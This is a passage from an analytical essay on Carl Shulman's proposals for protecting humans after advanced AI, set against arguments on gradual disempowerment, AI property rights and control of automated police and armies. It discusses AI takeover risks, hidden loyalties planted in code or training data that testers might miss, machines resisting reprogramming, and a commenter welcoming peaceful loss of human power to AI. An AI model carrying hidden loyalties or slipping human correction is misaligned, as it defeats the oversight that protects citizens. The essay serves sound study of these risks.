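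An AI that enjoys serving people would meet both standards, but Shulman is not fully satisfied with that. He discusses a story by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel about an AI whose makers design it to love a scientific mission that ends with its probe falling into the Sun. Schwitzgebel is torn about whether this is heroic or wrong. Shulman is more relaxed about unusual desires, noting that a sheepdog loves herding and that it would be cruel to prevent it. But he thinks it would be wrong to create some convenient desires, such as a willingness to seek out painful experiences.

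Giving AIs legal rights would not solve the problem by itself. An AI might own itself, vote and receive government payments, but Shulman says "these rights are just empty shells" if its maker has programmed it to hand over all its money and vote as the maker wishes. The maker could also gain votes by building more such AIs. So a law that freed AIs without regulating how companies design them could give those companies control of the state.

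The same objection applies in part to Shulman's own plan, because AIs that guard human endowments would not have chosen to want to do so either. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers must give an AI some preferences, so they may reasonably choose ones with good results. They add that respect for humans could be a small addition to a mind that is otherwise free to pursue its own aims. This is a better defence of AIs that lead their own lives than of AIs that only serve.

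### Who commands the automated police and army

Endowments and resource auctions also need someone to enforce them. In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman explained that democracies avoid coups partly because the losers of an election expect decent treatment and another chance to win. They also rely on soldiers who would refuse to take part, and automation removes those soldiers. Designers could make a robot police force obey only the president or also answer to parliament or the electorate, and their choice might be very hard to reverse.

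Wiblin pointed out that making all weapons follow human instructions would be unsafe if one general gave those instructions. Shulman agreed that the machines must refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must. They also have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, since otherwise the president's engineers could remove that refusal overnight. But to resist some humans and accept correction from others, a machine must be able to tell who is acting legally, which is hardest in a constitutional crisis. Shulman gave the example of Latin American countries where the president and congress were in conflict, the supreme court took a side or split, and the army decided who won.

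Shulman therefore wants legislatures to settle the rules in advance. A supermajority that includes opposition parties would approve these AI systems' motives and any later change to those motives, and rival parties would inspect the systems together. He cites the supervision of American elections as a precedent, because both parties take part in it. Courts would need the power to rule on violations immediately, since the whole transition could happen between two elections. He also suggests holding elections more often.

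Shulman wants similar safeguards between countries. American companies build the leading AI models, and he thinks Dutch politicians should use ASML's monopoly now to get assurances that their country will share in the benefits. He thinks they should also ask to have their own people at American data centres, and develop enough AI expertise at home to check what the models would do. He also wants early treaties on the oceans and space, because without them a country with a large lead in robotics could claim most of those resources without invading anyone.

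Inspectors could still miss a hidden loyalty, a tendency to side with a particular person or group in some rare situation, such as a civil war. Someone could plant it in the code or the training data, and testers might never recreate the situation that triggers it. Shulman doubts that governments could find every flaw in Windows if Microsoft were hiding them on purpose. Rivals might instead work together to write the code and assemble the data, so each could check everything that went into the AI. If that failed, they could agree on a simple recipe and each train their own copy. But several governments would then have AIs that could help them make weapons of mass destruction.

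Shulman admits that reforms this large would need a lot of foresight and meet great resistance. Wiblin noted that more frequent American elections, for example, would probably require a constitutional amendment. Timing is also a problem, because a party or country that is clearly ahead has less reason to accept limits on how it uses its lead.

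## Why ownership might not protect humans

Shulman wants people to settle the rules while their consent still matters. Several writers doubt that the rules would hold afterwards, because laws and property rights work partly through people's ability to withhold their labor, taxes and obedience. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this case at length. They argue that humans could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves step by step and never tries to seize power. They thank Shulman for feedback, so he presumably knew the argument, but he may not accept it.

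"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may get richer, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

Keeping everyone comfortable would be cheap. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. After their wealth doubled 16 times, that 1% would be enough to give everyone on Earth $500,000. This would take four years if each doubling took three months. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether people could stay rich after losing their influence.

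### When institutions no longer need people

People deliberately influence companies by striking or boycotting, and governments by voting. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence, though less visibly, simply because companies and governments need their work. About 60% of American output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, companies lose that reason to make what people want, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

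Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies after two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who might refuse an order. AI could do the policing, produce the income that governments tax, and predict a protest early enough for the state to stop it.

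In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this future to countries whose governments get their income from natural resources and neglect their citizens. The "curse" is that powerful people and organisations would lose their incentive to invest in everyone else. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that this would not guarantee neglect, since governments and companies might still care about people without needing them.

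Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution could make the problem worse. If the state collects the wealth that AI produces and hands it out, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs them. This is a serious objection to Shulman's plan, in which people live largely on resource income, because a government that can stop everyone's payments has power over everyone.

Shulman concedes the point for dictatorships. For democracies, he relies on voters and on automated police and soldiers that refuse illegal orders. This could work if people build these machines correctly and in time. But today a government that breaks the law needs help from thousands of people, who can each refuse for their own reasons. If most of the machines run copies of the same AI, one flaw could make them all obey illegal orders.

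### Owners who depend on managers

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) explains why shareholders already have little power over managers. A manager knows the business and thinks about it every day, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would also run new industries that the owners did not understand. Humans could therefore lose practical control long before they lost their majority of the shares.

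Shulman answers that aligned managers would be honest and loyal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Beren's essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, makes a similar argument. If the AIs working for humans were fully loyal and as capable as any others, humans would know as much as their rivals and would probably keep most of the capital, at least if nobody used violence. This is a good reply to Beren's point about managers, but it doesn't help owners who ask for the wrong thing. If owners ask only for the highest return, a loyal manager will pursue it even if the result is a society they dislike.

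Beren's main historical example is the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years, they were minor players at best. The fastest growth was in new businesses such as factories and railways, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. An aristocrat who kept his land missed most of this growth and had no practical way to buy a share of every new business.

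Commenters on LessWrong disagree about what to conclude from this history. One says that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that these are the families that survived, and asks about the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Even the surviving families are evidence for Beren's point about power, since they kept their money while their class lost control of the state.

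Shulman expects natural resources to eventually matter more than machines, which partly answers the analogy. Until then, humans who hold mainly land could fall behind the owners of machines, as the aristocrats did. They would gain from land's later rise in value only if they still owned it.

### How a small AI share could grow

Beren also argues that humans could lose their majority of the wealth without anyone taking it from them. If AIs can keep even a little of what they earn, they can invest it and earn more. Suppose the original owners lose 1% of their share to AIs in each round of growth. Their share would fall below half after 69 rounds, which would take a long time unless the rounds are short. Beren thinks the loss per round would be much larger, and it matters more if AIs also earn higher returns.

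Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans own 99% of all capital and AIs own 1%, and that human wealth doubles once a year while AI wealth doubles twice a year.

| Years from the start | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 99% |
| 3 | 8 times | 93% |
| 6 | 64 times | 61% |
| 7 | 128 times | 44% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 9% |

The human share falls below half during the seventh year, although by then humans are about a hundred times richer than at the start. The share would fall just as quickly if human wealth stayed constant and AI wealth doubled every year, because only the difference between the growth rates matters.

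That difference has to last for years, which might happen if AIs reinvested everything while humans spent part of their income, or if AIs found the best investments first. But humans could have AI advisers too. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out an argument that everyone would then earn about the same return. In that case, AIs that started with a 1% share would still have about 1%.

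The example also assumes that AIs can own things. If they own nothing, they have nothing to reinvest, and everything they produce belongs to whoever owns them. Humans as a group would still own everything, though a few might hold nearly all of it. Beren similarly proposes that humanity prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. Beren sees little economic reason to build such AIs, but a commenter on LessWrong expects companies to want them, because a worker who can pursue long-term goals is worth more.

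Shulman cannot adopt this remedy comfortably, because a ban on AI ownership would protect the human share by keeping AIs as property.

### Would AIs defend everyone's property?

One argument is that letting AIs own property would make humans safer. AIs with savings would want courts to protect those savings. If the strongest AIs took human property because humans were weak, older and weaker AIs would have reason to fear losing theirs next. Many AIs might therefore defend everyone's property rights, including those of humans. In Shulman's first interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that human rulers might similarly hesitate to seize their citizens' property because they rely on the rule of law for their own protection. Shulman agreed, but added that whoever set up the automated police could build in other arrangements.

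The argument is strongest if there are many AIs of roughly equal power and none can be sure of keeping its power. It is weaker if AIs can easily distinguish human property from their own. People have often enforced property rights carefully among themselves while taking land from outsiders. AIs could do the same, especially if they could reassure one another that they would take property only from humans.

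Secure property rights would not prevent the decline in the table either, since it involves no theft. They also would not guarantee that people could afford necessities. Someone with a fixed pension could fall into poverty if AIs bid up the price of energy, while someone who owned a share of the energy supply would gain. So it matters whether Shulman's endowment consists of money or resources.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful future in which humans and AIs share power and both benefit. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Beren's essay thinks a peaceful loss of human power need not be bad, because advanced AIs may deserve to shape the future as much as our children do. Another commenter replied by asking whether he could then have all of the first commenter's stuff. Peaceful sharing could be a good outcome, but if humans lost the final say without their consent,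 it would not be the outcome Shulman promises.

### Competition between companies and states

Some owners and governments would want to keep people involved even if machines were cheaper. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. An employer who liked the staff might keep them, but would then lose business to competitors who replaced theirs.

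Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, then to dismiss more senior staff, and in a few cases to end up with no human employees. They call that last step speculative, because people may remain better at long-range planning for years. But Shulman expects management to be among the first jobs AI takes over. If Drago and Laine are right about the order, humans will still hold the top jobs while most of the change happens, and will have longer to set the rules.

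Kulveit and colleagues argue that states face the same pressure. A country that relies on humans for defense and administration could fall behind one that automates them. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers need AI sooner.

The pressure to spend less on people should be strongest early on. When machines build more machines, growth depends on how much output goes into building them. In a simple model, a country that invests 70% of its output grows more than twice as fast as one that invests 30%, so a government that cuts its citizens' consumption gains a large advantage. Once the economy is so large that people can live very well on 0.01% of output, cutting even that would add almost nothing to growth.

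But the pressure to take decisions away from people does not fade in the same way. The faster the economy moves, the more a company or an army loses by waiting a day for human approval. Competition may therefore let people keep their incomes while their officials only sign what AI proposes.

Shulman told Patel that a major power left out of the industrial expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. A country one or two years ahead could delay building robot armies that might overthrow its own society, but it might take that risk once its rivals caught up. He proposes that governments make credible promises to one another early, but he doesn't guarantee that they will.

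### How the losses could add up

If people lose influence over the economy, they could also lose influence over politics and culture, which could make the economic loss harder to reverse. Suppose a company tells its AI to raise profits legally. The AI replaces most of the staff and writes a persuasive case for looser rules on automation. A minister asks another AI how to cut costs, and it recommends the automation that the new rules allow. A man who has lost his job asks an AI companion to cheer him up, and it does this so well that he loses interest in politics. Every AI has done what its user asked, but people now have less influence over the company, the ministry and the next election.

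Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state also gives more power to whoever shapes their opinions. Companies already use money to influence both politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Ideas have needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would tend to disappear with them. AIs could remove this natural safeguard by keeping an idea going without people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing ended up in the training data of later models, and users can now draw out similar behavior from other companies' AIs with a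 few lines of text. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating, so it doesn't show that culture can survive without a human audience.

The closest Shulman comes to answering this concern is to suggest that AI could make people much better at finding the truth. In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined political opponents each training an AI to make accurate predictions, then finding that their AIs agreed on the facts. Watchdogs could check every major government decision cheaply. If even 5% of voters switched to whichever party an honest AI predicted would leave them better off, politicians would have a strong reason to improve people's lives.

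Shulman also thinks this could go wrong if people choose an AI that protects their beliefs and it discourages them from thinking about how it does so. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better. Better understanding would help people notice that they were losing influence, but they would still need a government that will respond.

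*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence. Mass unemployment or a political crisis could stop companies from building data centers, and voters could turn against AI while they still have power. Shulman's faster timetable leaves less time for this, since the transition might be over before the next election.

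### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept that developers might learn to make AI do what they intend, but they disagree about whether that would be enough to protect humans. Drago and Laine want AIs that serve individual users, spread widely enough that everyone has some control. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in effect, that society can drift away from human interests even if every AI follows its instructions. Shulman wants some AIs to have wider loyalties, such as to a constitution. The closest existing example he gives is that Anthropic trains its chatbot on written principles. This suggests that developers can give an AI rules beyond obedience to the user. But a company chose those principles, and Shulman says that guarding a democracy would be far more demanding.

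The disagreement about votes is partly about countries that live on resource revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beblawi and Luciani's 1987 book on Arab "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil and need little tax from citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics. Norway is evidence that an established democracy can receive great oil wealth and stay democratic. Neither case is conclusive, because countries that found oil under weak governments might have been badly governed anyway, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Rentier states also still need human soldiers, so a government with loyal machines could be more independent of its citizens than any rentier state.

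History gives little reason to expect early arrangements to last without help. Aristocrats wrote the laws for centuries and still lost their position. Shulman mentions the Soviet Union, where Gorbachev rose to the top while thinking much of the system was terrible, and then refused to hold the country together by force. He hopes AIs will preserve arrangements better, because they can pass the same motives on to their successors. If that works, it could protect an endowment for humans for a very long time. It could just as easily protect a dictatorship from a leader like Gorbachev, so much depends on who first sets the AIs' motives.

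Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same competitive pressures as Shulman, but they differ from him on whether governments can resist them. They cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that competition strongly affects how well states treat their people, and that a technology can make people worse off by helping unequal states win. Like Shulman, Kulveit and colleagues think costly rules invite pressure to relax them, so they expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary. Shulman compares a ban on automated armies to a ban on nuclear weapons, which would need a system able to stop anyone who broke it. He has some hope because no major power wants AI to overthrow its government. That shared interest gives rulers a reason to cooperate against an AI takeover, but much less reason to prevent gradual disempowerment, since a ruler may gain power when the state no longer needs its citizens.
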